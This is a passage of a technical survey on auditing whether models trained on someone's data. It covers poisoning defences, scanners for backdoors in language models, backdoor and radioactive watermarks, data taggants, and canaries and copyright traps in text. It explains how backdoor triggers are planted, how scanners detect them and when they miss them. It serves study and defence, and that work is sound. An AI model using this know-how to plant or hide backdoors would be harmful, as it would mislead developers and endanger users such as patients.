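Levine and Feizi certified the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The difference probably reflects how much data each task needs. A model can learn digits from a small part of the data, so the developer can divide the data into more parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task takes $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence of its kind, provided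 the individual models learn efficiently enough from their data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model that never trained on poisoned data. An owner who marks data with a backdoor relies on the same assumption.

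The certificate also limits what an audit can prove, much as differential privacy does. Suppose the hospital inserts three marked X-rays, and the vendor's model gives an answer to a triggered X-ray with a certificate of three. The model would have given the same answer without the marked X-rays, so that answer can't be evidence that the vendor used them. But Tsipras and colleagues used 75 altered pictures for their smallest CIFAR-10 backdoors, so a certificate of nine would not rule out that a mark of that size changed the answer.

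### Finding backdoors in language models

Neural Cleanse tries every possible output class, which is impractical for a language model that can produce any sequence of tens of thousands of tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting memorisation. A language model tends to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor and can reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

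1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. Find the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also draws less information from the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt.
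4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

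Many of the backdoors also responded to incomplete triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes scanning easier, but it also means a backdoor may respond to phrases its creator never chose.

The scanner depends on the model reproducing the trigger, which may not happen if the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to that trigger.

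Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters to compare ways of finding triggers. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it, but found strings that broke the model's safeguards for other reasons. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. A defender would not normally know that the trigger was on the list, so this result is optimistic.

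Hughes and colleagues warn that a string can produce the behaviour without being a planted trigger. In one model that should have labelled harmful requests "unsafe", 97% of the random tokens changed the label. They could exclude most of these false positives by measuring how each string affected the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour, but this measurement requires white-box access.

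Other researchers look for backdoors using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found features common to different backdoors in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on these features also detected kinds of backdoors that were not in their training data. *LLM Forensics* (2026) cautions that a feature that detects the trigger may not control the response.

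An auditor without white-box access has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model's outputs back to it as input. This exposed hidden backdoors more reliably than repeating a fixed prompt.

### Testing for a trigger the owner already knows

A data owner has an easier task than these defenders because the owner chose the trigger. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) describes an audit in which the owner queries a suspect model with pairs of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, and compares the outputs using a hypothesis test.

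The ToxScreen rankings illustrate the advantage. In one model, 344 random tokens outranked the real trigger, so a defender would have had little chance of finding it. Suppose that a hospital had drawn its trigger at random from the same list and recorded it before release. If the vendor had not used the marked data, the trigger would be equally likely to take any of the roughly 24,001 places, so the p-value for place 345 would be 345/24,001, or about 0.014. This calculation would not apply to the actual ToxScreen trigger, "pls", because its creators chose it deliberately and the word might affect how likely a model is to comply even without poisoning.

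A general scan can also support the hospital's claim. If an independent expert recovers the hospital's mark from the vendor's model without knowing it beforehand, the vendor can hardly argue that the hospital chose the mark after querying the model. But the expert would need the model's parameters, and the recovered pattern may look quite different from the original, as it did in two of the Neural Cleanse experiments. If the scan finds a different trigger, it shows only that the model has a backdoor, which could have come from anyone's data.

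Outlier scores can serve a similar purpose if a court gives the auditor access to the training data. Tran and colleagues' filter always removes a fixed number of examples, so the removal of an example is not evidence of a planted pattern. The auditor could instead measure how much the features vary along the direction in which they vary most. The top singular value measures this variation, and it rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when plane images containing the trigger were added to the bird class. But the value also differs between clean classes (it was 1,017 in another class), so the auditor would need clean data of the same kind for comparison.

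### Certifying that a mark can be verified

A vendor's system may compress or otherwise alter the hospital's test images before classifying them. *CertDW* (2025) points out that existing methods for verifying marked datasets rely on the implicit assumption that nothing interferes with the queries or the answers. It provides a guarantee that holds under limited interference.

The guarantee builds on randomised smoothing, a defence against manipulated inputs. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. As *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) explains, one can then calculate a certified radius, the size of change up to which the prediction is certain to stay the same. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, if the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the predictions,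 with $p$ above one half, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, a response that appears in 90% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.64, and one that appears in 99% has a radius of 1.16.

CertDW applies this idea to the mark. It measures how stable a suspect model's response to the mark is under noise and compares the result with the stability of clean models, which were trained without the marked data. It uses conformal prediction to rank the suspect model, here the vendor's, among the clean models, similar to the hospital's ranking of one record among known non-members.

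This ranking partly addresses Zhang and colleagues' objection to ordinary membership inference, because it keeps the data fixed and varies the model. It still depends on the vendor's model, if innocent, behaving like the clean models, which is harder to ensure when the vendor's architecture is secret. The radius covers only small changes, and ordinary processing such as cropping can change an image far more.

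Later work extends the approach to pre-trained language models (*DSSmoothing*, 2026) and image generators (*Cert-LAS*, 2026). *Cert-LAS*, which verifies who owns a generator, adds noise to the generator's parameters and calculates how far someone could change them before verification might fail.

### What a mark has to survive

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking for Contrastive Learning* (2026) requires a data mark to remain detectable when developers adapt the model to new tasks. Routine cleaning and augmentation can weaken the mark before or during the original training.

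Augmentation usually weakens a mark without destroying it. CutMix reduced the success rate of one backdoor from 57% to 23%, making the backdoor much less useful to an attacker. A rate of 23% may still be enough for a data owner, who only has to show that the response is clearly more common than in clean models. *Domain Watermark* (2023) proves that its own test can also succeed with a response rate below 100%. In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, clean networks gave the target label to between 0% and 8% of triggered pictures. A response rate of 23% is far stronger evidence against a baseline of 0% than against one of 8%, so an owner should measure the baseline for the chosen mark on several clean models.

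Filtering is a greater danger, because a mark has no effect if the developer removes every example that carries it. Designers therefore test their marks against filters. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) runs spectral signatures on its marked code to check whether the mark can be detected. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz et al. (2025) tested their marks on ImageNet with modern training methods and several defences. They could still identify models trained on the marked data, and the marks did not reduce the models' accuracy.

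Backdoor scanners may be less of a threat to marks in language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model, and that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. An owner still can't assume a mark will stay hidden from someone who has the model's parameters.

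## Marking images and labelled data so that training on them can be detected

In backdoor watermarking, a data owner plants a backdoor in a dataset before release and later tests suspect models for it. The test needs only the model's answers, but the backdoor may harm honest users of the data. A model's response to the trigger is also convincing evidence that it was trained on the data only if the auditor knows how models trained on other data respond to the same trigger. Most later designs try to solve one of these problems.

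### Testing for a planted backdoor

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, marked 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. They followed BadNets, adding a white square or a black line to each of these images as the trigger and giving them all the same label, the target class. In some versions the pattern was mostly transparent. Models trained on the marked data lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and assigned between 74% and 99.5% of test images with the trigger to the target class.

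The audit compares each image with itself:

1. The auditor takes ordinary images that do not belong to the target class.
2. The auditor queries the suspect model with each image twice, without and with the trigger, and notes the probability of the target class each time.
3. A paired t-test checks whether the trigger raises this probability, on average, by more than a margin chosen in advance.

Suppose a hospital has marked its X-rays with "pneumonia" as the target class, and sets a margin of 0.2. It tests a vendor's model on five X-rays of healthy patients:

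| X-ray | "Pneumonia" without trigger | "Pneumonia" with trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The differences have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.263, so

$$t = \frac{0.70-0.20}{0.263/\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.2,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.007. If the vendor's model ignored the trigger, the mean difference would be near zero, well below the margin, and the p-value would be close to 1.

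*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, a longer study by the same group, marked 10% of the training data and used 100 images per test. The tests gave p-values between $10^{-23}$ and $10^{-181}$ for image classifiers trained on the marked data. They gave a p-value of 1 for classifiers trained on clean data and for marked classifiers queried with the wrong trigger. The method also worked on movie reviews, with a word or sentence as the trigger, and on graphs of social networks.

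The study also derives how often the trigger has to work. Let $W$ be the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, $\beta$ an upper limit on the probability it gives that class without the trigger, $\tau$ the margin and $m$ the number of images. The test succeeds at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W-\beta-\tau) > t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W(1-W)},$$

where $t_{1-\alpha}$ is the critical value of the t-distribution. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a margin of 0.2 and a significance level of 0.01, the trigger has to work on about 37% of images if the auditor tests 100, and on about 55% if the auditor tests 20. In one experiment described earlier, CutMix training reduced a backdoor's success rate to 23%. That would be too low for this test with 100 images, but high enough with a margin of 0.05. An owner who expects developers to use strong augmentation should therefore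 choose a small margin, and check on clean models that they stay below it.

If the model returns only labels, the evidence is weaker. The label-only test in the same study gave p-values of up to 0.018 for ImageNet models that had trained on the marked data. The test ranks classes by their numbers, which are arbitrary, so the study advises choosing a target class near the middle of the numbering. It may work better to count how many triggered images the model assigns to the target class. If clean models assign 8% of triggered images to that class and the suspect model assigns 23 out of 100, the p-value is about 0.000003, provided that the 8% rate also holds for innocent vendors' models.

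Wrong labels make these marks easy to find. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the labels correct, and reports that its marks worked on text, images and audio while preserving performance on the original tasks.

### Harm to honest users

Even when the marked images are correctly labelled, the mark teaches the model to make a mistake. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026), a scheme for chest X-rays, uses "No Finding" as the target class, meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. Models trained on the marked data gave this answer for every marked X-ray of a patient with disease. Anyone who could reproduce the mark could therefore make a research partner's model miss an illness.

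Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, tried to reduce this danger by making the planted mistakes unpredictable. The owner gives each triggered training image a random label, so the model learns to give scattered answers when the trigger is present. The researchers measured the scatter by entropy, which for ten classes ranges from 0, when every answer is the same, to about 2.30, when the answers are evenly spread. On CIFAR-10, the entropy was 2.25 for this mark and 0 for BadNets.

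Since no single class is the target, the auditor tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the true class by more than 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered this probability by an average of 0.76 in a model trained on the marked data and by 0.002 in a clean model. A second version, which keeps the labels correct, reduced accuracy more, from 92.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 59.6% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

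An attacker who finds the trigger can no longer choose the model's answer, but can still make it wrong 92% of the time. A random misdiagnosis may be no better for a patient than a chosen one. The evidence is also less specific, because many changes to an image make an ordinary model less confident. On ImageNet, the trigger from the correct-label version lowered a clean model's probability for the true class by 0.14, more than half of the margin.

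### Marks that plant no mistake

*Domain Watermark*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, reversed the approach by using a mark that makes a model correctly classify unusual images it would otherwise get wrong. The owner first trains a small network to restyle images so strongly that ordinary classifiers fail on them, with a penalty that limits how far the restyling distorts each image's class. The owner keeps the restyled images private because they are conspicuous, and makes faint changes to some of the ordinary images without changing their labels. These changes are optimised so that a model trained on the altered images also learns to classify the restyled ones. Another term in the optimisation keeps the model from improving equally on other unusual styles, which would make the result less distinctive.

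When 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were altered, models trained on the marked data classified 90% of restyled images correctly, compared with 13% for a clean model, which is barely better than guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 58% and 6%. The marked model's accuracy on ordinary Tiny-ImageNet images was 59%, close to its accuracy on restyled ones, and Guo and colleagues explain that ordinary accuracy limits how well the mark can work. The audit compares the true-class probability of an image before and after restyling, and a small drop is evidence of training on the marked data. The p-values were about $10^{-54}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-6}$ on Tiny-ImageNet.

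HoneyImage (Zhu et al., 2025) marks a dataset using images that are already hard to classify. To find them, the owner trains two models, each on half of the dataset, and measures the loss on every image under the model that did not train on it. The images with the highest loss make good marks because a model is likely to classify them correctly only if it trained on them. The owner then alters these images slightly over 20 rounds, without changing their labels, to widen the gap in loss between models trained with and without them.

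To test a suspect model, the auditor compares its loss on each marked image with the loss of the owner's model, which never trained on the marked images. If the suspect model's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, the auditor counts the image as used. Zhu and colleagues tried this on 3,338 private photographs of skin lesions, 100 of which were marked. The test identified 81% of the marked images in models that had trained on them, at a false-positive rate of 13%. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.66 for a version of LiRA applied to randomly chosen images. When the suspect model had a different architecture from the owner's, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.97.

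A false positive rate of 13% per image is too high to support a claim about one patient's photograph. Over the whole set of 100, though, a model like those in the experiment should give about 13 positives if it was not trained on the images and about 81 if it was.

Zhu and colleagues report that models correctly classified 98.8% of the skin images marked by HoneyImage, compared with 1% for BadNets. This is weaker evidence that HoneyImage does no harm than it first appears, because the models had trained on the marked images, and a model that has memorised a difficult image will usually classify it correctly. The figure shows that the labels were still right and learnable. Testing whether the marks affect diagnosis would require comparing the accuracy on new patients of models trained with and without the marks.

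### When an innocent model reacts

A tiny p-value from the t-test shows that the suspect model would react to the trigger on other images. It doesn't show how often an innocent developer's model would react. The 2020 study by Li, Zhang and colleagues tested no models from innocent developers, and the later studies tested only a few kinds, mostly models trained on a clean version of the owner's dataset.

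Chest X-rays are often larger than 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, and developers shrink them before training, which can erase a faint mark. Kulkarni and colleagues found that one mark that works well on photographs produced the target class for only 17% of X-rays. Their method, X-Mark, trains a network to draw a different pattern on each X-ray, concentrated on the chest, and penalises fine detail that would disappear when the image shrinks. They tested it on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. In a model trained on the marked data, the pattern raised the probability of "No Finding" by an average of 0.84, with a p-value of about $10^{-53}$.

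In a model that had never trained on marked data, the same patterns raised the probability by an average of 0.26, just above the test's margin of 0.25. The test used 100 images, so the p-value was 0.41 and the model passed as innocent. If the average and the spread stayed the same, about 5,000 images would have given a p-value below 0.05 and a false accusation. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier method, which had an average increase of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.058, and for that method about 110 images would have been enough for a false accusation. They say X-Mark reduces the probability of false positives by 12%, but this appears to be the relative drop from 0.29 to 0.26, since they did not measure an error rate over many innocent models.

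Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that clean models, those trained without marked images, respond to the patterns because they resemble features that X-ray classifiers learn anyway. The training of the network that draws the patterns offers a more direct explanation. It rewards patterns that make a clean classifier predict "No Finding", so the network learns to mislead clean models. This would also explain two results that look like strengths. The mark worked even when the owner had marked very few images, which Kulkarni and colleagues themselves attribute to the sensitivity of clean models, and it still worked after they removed most of the units in one of the model's layers.

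Domain watermarks and HoneyImage carry the opposite risk, that an innocent model will perform better than the owner expects. A vendor's model trained on a much larger and more varied collection of X-rays might classify restyled images correctly, or have a low loss on the hospital's most difficult cases, without having used the hospital's data. Either result would wrongly suggest misuse.

An owner can measure the FPR by training clean models and counting how many react. If none of 20 clean models reacts, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the owner would need about 300 clean models, none of which reacts. Even then, as with certified marks, the result would apply only to vendors whose models resemble those the owner trained.

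### Radioactive data: a random direction

If the owner chooses part of the mark at random and keeps it secret, the auditor can calculate the false positive rate without any clean models, because the training of a model that didn't use the marked data can't have depended on that random choice.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, applied this to images. If a classifier computes $d$ features for each image, its last layer has $d$ weights for each class. The layer multiplies the features by each class's weights and adds up the results, and the class with the largest total wins. The method has three steps:

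1. For each class, the owner draws a random direction $u$ in the space of features.
2. The owner makes small changes to the pixels of some images in that class, so that their features move in the direction $u$. The changes take into account that developers may crop or resize the images.
3. After the vendor has trained its model, the auditor computes the cosine $c$ between $u$ and the weights $w$ of that class. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

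Training on the marked images pulls $w$ towards $u$. If the vendor did not use them, $u$ is a random direction unrelated to $w$, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. For a positive cosine, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - I_{c^2}\!\left(\frac{1}{2},\frac{d-1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in standard statistical software. When $d$ is large, the cosine roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 512 features the standard deviation is 0.044. A cosine of 0.1 then gives a p-value of about 0.012, and a cosine of 0.2 gives about 0.0000025.

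The vendor's network usually learns different features than the network the owner used to make the marks. The auditor therefore runs unmarked images through both networks and fits a linear map from the vendor's features to the owner's. The same map converts the vendor's weights into the owner's feature space, where the auditor can compare them with $u$. The formula still holds because the owner drew $u$ at random.

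Each class gives a separate p-value. Fisher's method combines $k$ of them into

$$Z = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom if the vendor did not use the data. Ten classes with a p-value of 0.2 each give a combined value of 0.04, and 100 such classes give about 0.0000001. Datasets with many classes can therefore reveal a much fainter mark. According to the 2025 survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, a later evaluation found that this white-box test had limitations when a dataset had few classes or few images per class. A hospital whose X-rays fall into two categories would be in this position.

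Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When 1% of the training images were marked, the p-value was below 0.0001 for a network trained from scratch with ordinary augmentation. The network's accuracy changed by at most about 0.1%. Even when half of the images were marked, each class's weights still pointed mainly towards the features that distinguish the class, with a cosine of about 0.6.

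Few vendors would hand over their parameters, but an auditor who can see only the model's probabilities can still check whether its loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones. The survey reports strong results for this black-box version. However, the formula for the cosine does not apply to losses, so the auditor needs another way to calculate the FPR. If the vendor allows unlimited queries, the auditor could also train a copy that imitates the model and examine the copy's weights.

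### Data taggants: random inputs with secret labels

Bouaziz and colleagues designed data taggants to use random marks and require only black-box access to the model. The owner creates a set of keys, which are random patterns that look nothing like the images in the dataset, and secretly draws a random label for each one. The owner then slightly alters some ordinary images, without changing their labels, so that a model trained on them will tend to give each key its secret label. This is targeted clean-label poisoning with the keys as the targets, and the keys themselves never appear in the released data.

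The auditor runs the suspect model on the keys and counts how often it gives the secret label. With 20 keys and 1,000 classes, the auditor might count a hit whenever the secret label is among the model's ten most likely answers. A model not trained on the marked data then has a 1% chance of a hit on each key, and a probability of 0.001 of three or more hits out of 20. This holds even if the model gives every key the same answer, because the owner drew each label independently and with equal chances. The test works less well with few classes. With two diagnoses, a model not trained on the marked data has a 50% chance of matching each key, and even ten matches out of ten would give a p-value of about 0.001.

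The planted response does little harm, because no honest user would ask a diagnostic model to classify a random pattern. Before querying the model, the owner has to choose the number of keys and the rule for counting hits.

### Publishing one of two versions

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, avoid planting any particular response. Their method looks for the ordinary effects of training, as membership inference does, but creates its own non-members:

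1. The owner makes two versions of each item, with different faint marks.
2. The owner chooses one of the two at random, publishes it and keeps the other secret.
3. The auditor scores both versions on the suspect model, using any membership score, such as the loss.
4. The auditor counts the items for which the published version looks more like a member than the secret one.

Even if the developer did not use the published data, the model may score one version of an item higher than the other, perhaps because one mark makes the image slightly clearer. But the owner chose which version to publish at random, so the higher-scoring version has a 50% chance of being the published one. With 1,000 X-rays, a model that was not trained on them should score the published version higher for about 500. If the vendor's model does so for 560, the p-value is about 0.00008.

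This solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues raised about membership inference on ordinary data. The held-out version has the same date, patient, doctor and image content as the published one, and the random choice between them lets the auditor calculate the false positive rate. The auditor does not need reference models or a well-calibrated score, because a poor score reduces the power of the test without making false positives more likely. Owners use rank tests for random strings in text based on the same logic.

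Huang and colleagues also use a sequential test, in which the auditor queries the items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test accounts for checking the evidence repeatedly, which would otherwise increase the chance of a false positive.

The main limitation is statistical power. Suppose the vendor trained on only a tenth of the hospital's X-rays, and its model prefers the published version 70% of the time for those and 50% for the rest. The overall rate is then 52%, and the hospital would need about 3,400 X-rays to expect a p-value of 0.01. Stronger marks would make the two versions easier to tell apart, but the marks would also be easier to notice and more likely to obscure something a doctor needs to see.

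| Method | Access needed | Effect on data and honest users | Basis of the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor | Probabilities, or labels for a weaker test | Plants a mistake that others can exploit; labels often wrong | Reactions of clean models |
| Untargeted backdoor | Probabilities | Plants unpredictable mistakes; can lower accuracy | Reactions of clean models |
| X-Mark | Probabilities | Faint changes; plants a false "No Finding" | Reactions of clean models, which can be strong |
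| Domain watermark | Probabilities | Faint changes; plants no mistake | Failure of clean models on restyled images |
| HoneyImage | Probabilities | Faint changes to difficult images | Threshold based on the owner's own models |
| Radioactive data | Parameters for the exact test | Faint changes | Random directions |
| Data taggants | Labels, preferably ranked | Faint changes; plants responses to meaningless images | Random labels |
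| Paired versions | Whatever the membership score needs | Faint changes | Random choice between versions |

An owner could combine some of these methods. HoneyImage finds the images on which training leaves the clearest signal, but it has no reliable way to set the threshold. If the hospital made two versions of each difficult image and published one at random, it could use that signal and calculate a p-value from the random choices.

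Copies of a published X-ray all carry the same mark, so a positive result does not show where the vendor got the X-ray. If the hospital shares its X-rays with several partners, it could make a separate random choice for each partner. A model trained on one partner's copy would then tend to match the choices made for that partner more than 50% of the time, and those made for the others about 50% of the time. The hospital could thus tell which copy had reached the vendor.

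## Canaries and watermarks in text

If an owner randomly chooses which of two marked versions of an image to publish, they can use that random choice to calculate an audit's false positive rate. The same idea works for text, where the simplest mark is a canary, a random string that the owner inserts into documents before release. A model trained on the documents should predict the canary better than other strings the owner could have inserted.

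### The rank test

Suppose the hospital generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random and adds it to every note in its next batch for a vendor. An auditor later measures the loss of the vendor's model on all 1,000 codes. If the vendor trained on the notes, the inserted code should have one of the lowest losses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this test has a known limit on false accusations. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of candidate strings, $x$ the string drawn from it and $f$ the suspect model. If every candidate is equally likely to be drawn, and $f$ does not depend on the draw, then

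$$\Pr\big[\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X}) \le k\big] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

To prove this, start with one fixed model. At most $k$ strings can occupy its first $k$ places, so a random draw picks one of them with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. The same limit applies to every model that training could have produced, and therefore to the average over all of them:

$$\Pr_{f,x}\big[\text{rank} \le k\big] = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\Pr_x\big[\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X}) \le k\big]\Big] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

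If the hospital makes an accusation only when its code ranks among the first 10 of 1,000, its false positive rate is at most 1%. Ordinary notes lack this guarantee because nobody drew them at random from a known list of alternatives.

Several canaries give stronger evidence than one. Suppose the hospital sends 20 batches, each with its own list and its own draw, and ten of the 20 codes land in the top tenth of their lists. If the vendor did not train on the notes, about two should do so. The probability of ten or more is at most

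$$\sum_{i=10}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{20-i} \approx 0.000007,$$

or about 7 in a million. This holds even if the model's losses on different codes are related, because the draws themselves were independent.

The proof has three practical requirements. The draw must be random, since a code that staff make up may follow a pattern the model has already learned. The hospital must also record the list and the draw before it queries the model, preferably with a third party, so that it can't choose the code after seeing the results. Finally, the code must not appear in any other text, because a vendor's model could then learn it without training on the notes. Zhang and colleagues suggest a meaningless string that only a web crawler is likely to read, such as one in a hidden part of a web page.

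### Copyright traps

The rank test limits false accusations, but it detects misuse only if models memorise the inserted string. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition this takes. They borrowed the idea of a trap from mapmakers, who have long added fictitious streets to expose copying.

The researchers worked with the team behind CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of text. Before training, they inserted a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Another language model generated most of the traps, and the researchers repeated each of these between 1 and 1,000 times at random places in its book. CroissantLLM trained on each book twice. To score a trap, the researchers divided CroissantLLM's loss on it by the loss of the public model LLaMA-2 7B, then compared the result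 with scores for similar strings that they had never inserted.

| Trap length | AUC, 10 repetitions | AUC, 100 repetitions | AUC, 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Existing membership tests on books without traps had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, so the longest traps made otherwise undetectable use partly detectable. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token string add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. With an AUC of 0.748, the test ranks an inserted trap above an unused string only about three times in four, so an author with one book could not prove use this way. A publisher with 20 such books, each compared with one unused string, could expect the trap to rank higher in about 15 of them, which has a p-value of 0.02.

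Less predictable strings left a stronger signal. Among 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least predictable. Repeating a real 50-token passage from the book 100 times had no detectable effect. When the researchers stored each of the model's parameters in 4 bits, as developers often do to save memory, the best AUC fell only to 0.70.

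### One random string across many documents

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) put the same random string into many documents instead of repeating it within one. The auditor compares the model's loss on this string with its losses on many unused random strings of the same length, and reports the result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the inserted string's loss and the average for the unused strings.

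When Wei and colleagues marked more documents, the signal in models with 70 million parameters grew quickly up to about 200 documents and little after that. Longer strings gave stronger evidence because an average over more characters varies less between unused strings. When they kept the number of marked documents at 256 and added more unmarked text, the signal weakened in the 70-million-parameter model but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

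Wei and colleagues could not train a very large model, so they looked for strings in existing data that resembled their marks. Programmers often post hashes, which are fixed-length codes that are computed from files and look like random characters. The researchers tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes from the StackExchange portion of its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, had Z-scores below −10, including one that occurred only 12 times.

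This is far less repetition than the copyright traps needed, probably in large part because BLOOM trained on about two tokens per parameter and CroissantLLM on about 2,300. Spreading the copies across documents may also help. Two hashes that BLOOM had memorised poorly despite many occurrences were concentrated in a single document, so they appeared in fewer training batches. An owner testing a small modern model should expect to need repetition closer to that of the traps, since such models can also train on many tokens per parameter (about 4,000 for OLMo 2 1B).

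The BLOOM experiment also shows why a canary must be unique. Some hashes, such as the one for an empty file, appear in error messages and code in many places. If a model had memorized such a hash, that would not show that its developer had trained it on any particular website.

A Z-score of −4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003 only if the losses on unused strings are normally distributed. Wei and colleagues found that they roughly were. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can use the rank test with tens of thousands of unused strings.

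### Lookalike letters and synonyms

Because random strings are easy to notice in a printed text, Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets. A secret random number determines which of 28 letters to replace, either throughout the collection or separately for each word. A reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer breaks the altered words into rare fragments. The word-by-word version gave about as strong a signal as a random string of 20 characters.

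This mark weakens when several owners use it. A word has only a few possible altered spellings, so a model trained on many marked collections learns most of them, including those that a given owner did not choose. Random strings did not interfere with one another in this way.

Lookalike letters also make text less useful to machines. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) applied them to the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. The accuracy of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, fell from 52.7% to 23.6%. If a hospital marked its notes this way, its own search system might no longer find the word "penicillin".

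*LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms, which a model is more likely to memorise. The text stays readable, and the paper reports better detection than earlier watermarks. But if a fixed rule chooses the synonyms, the owner has no list of equally likely alternatives and can't use the rank test. In a medical note, even a close synonym may change the meaning.

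### Deduplication and filtering

Developers routinely remove repeated text before training, which threatens any mark that relies on exact repetition. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, which leaves a trap inside a book untouched. Removing repeated passages takes much more computation and can harm a model's performance on some tasks. They also found that common filters based on simple rules or perplexity did not remove their traps. But removing repeated passages would leave only one copy of each trap, and one copy had almost no effect.

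*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes inserting slightly different versions of a trap, so that a search for exact copies would not find them all. The auditor then tests the model on the original version, expecting it to have learned that version partly from the near-copies.

Hiding a trap from readers is easier on a website than in a book. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible element of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. Such a trap may be lost if the developer extracts only the visible text. Similarly, a vendor that removes names and record numbers to protect patients may also remove the hospital's codes.

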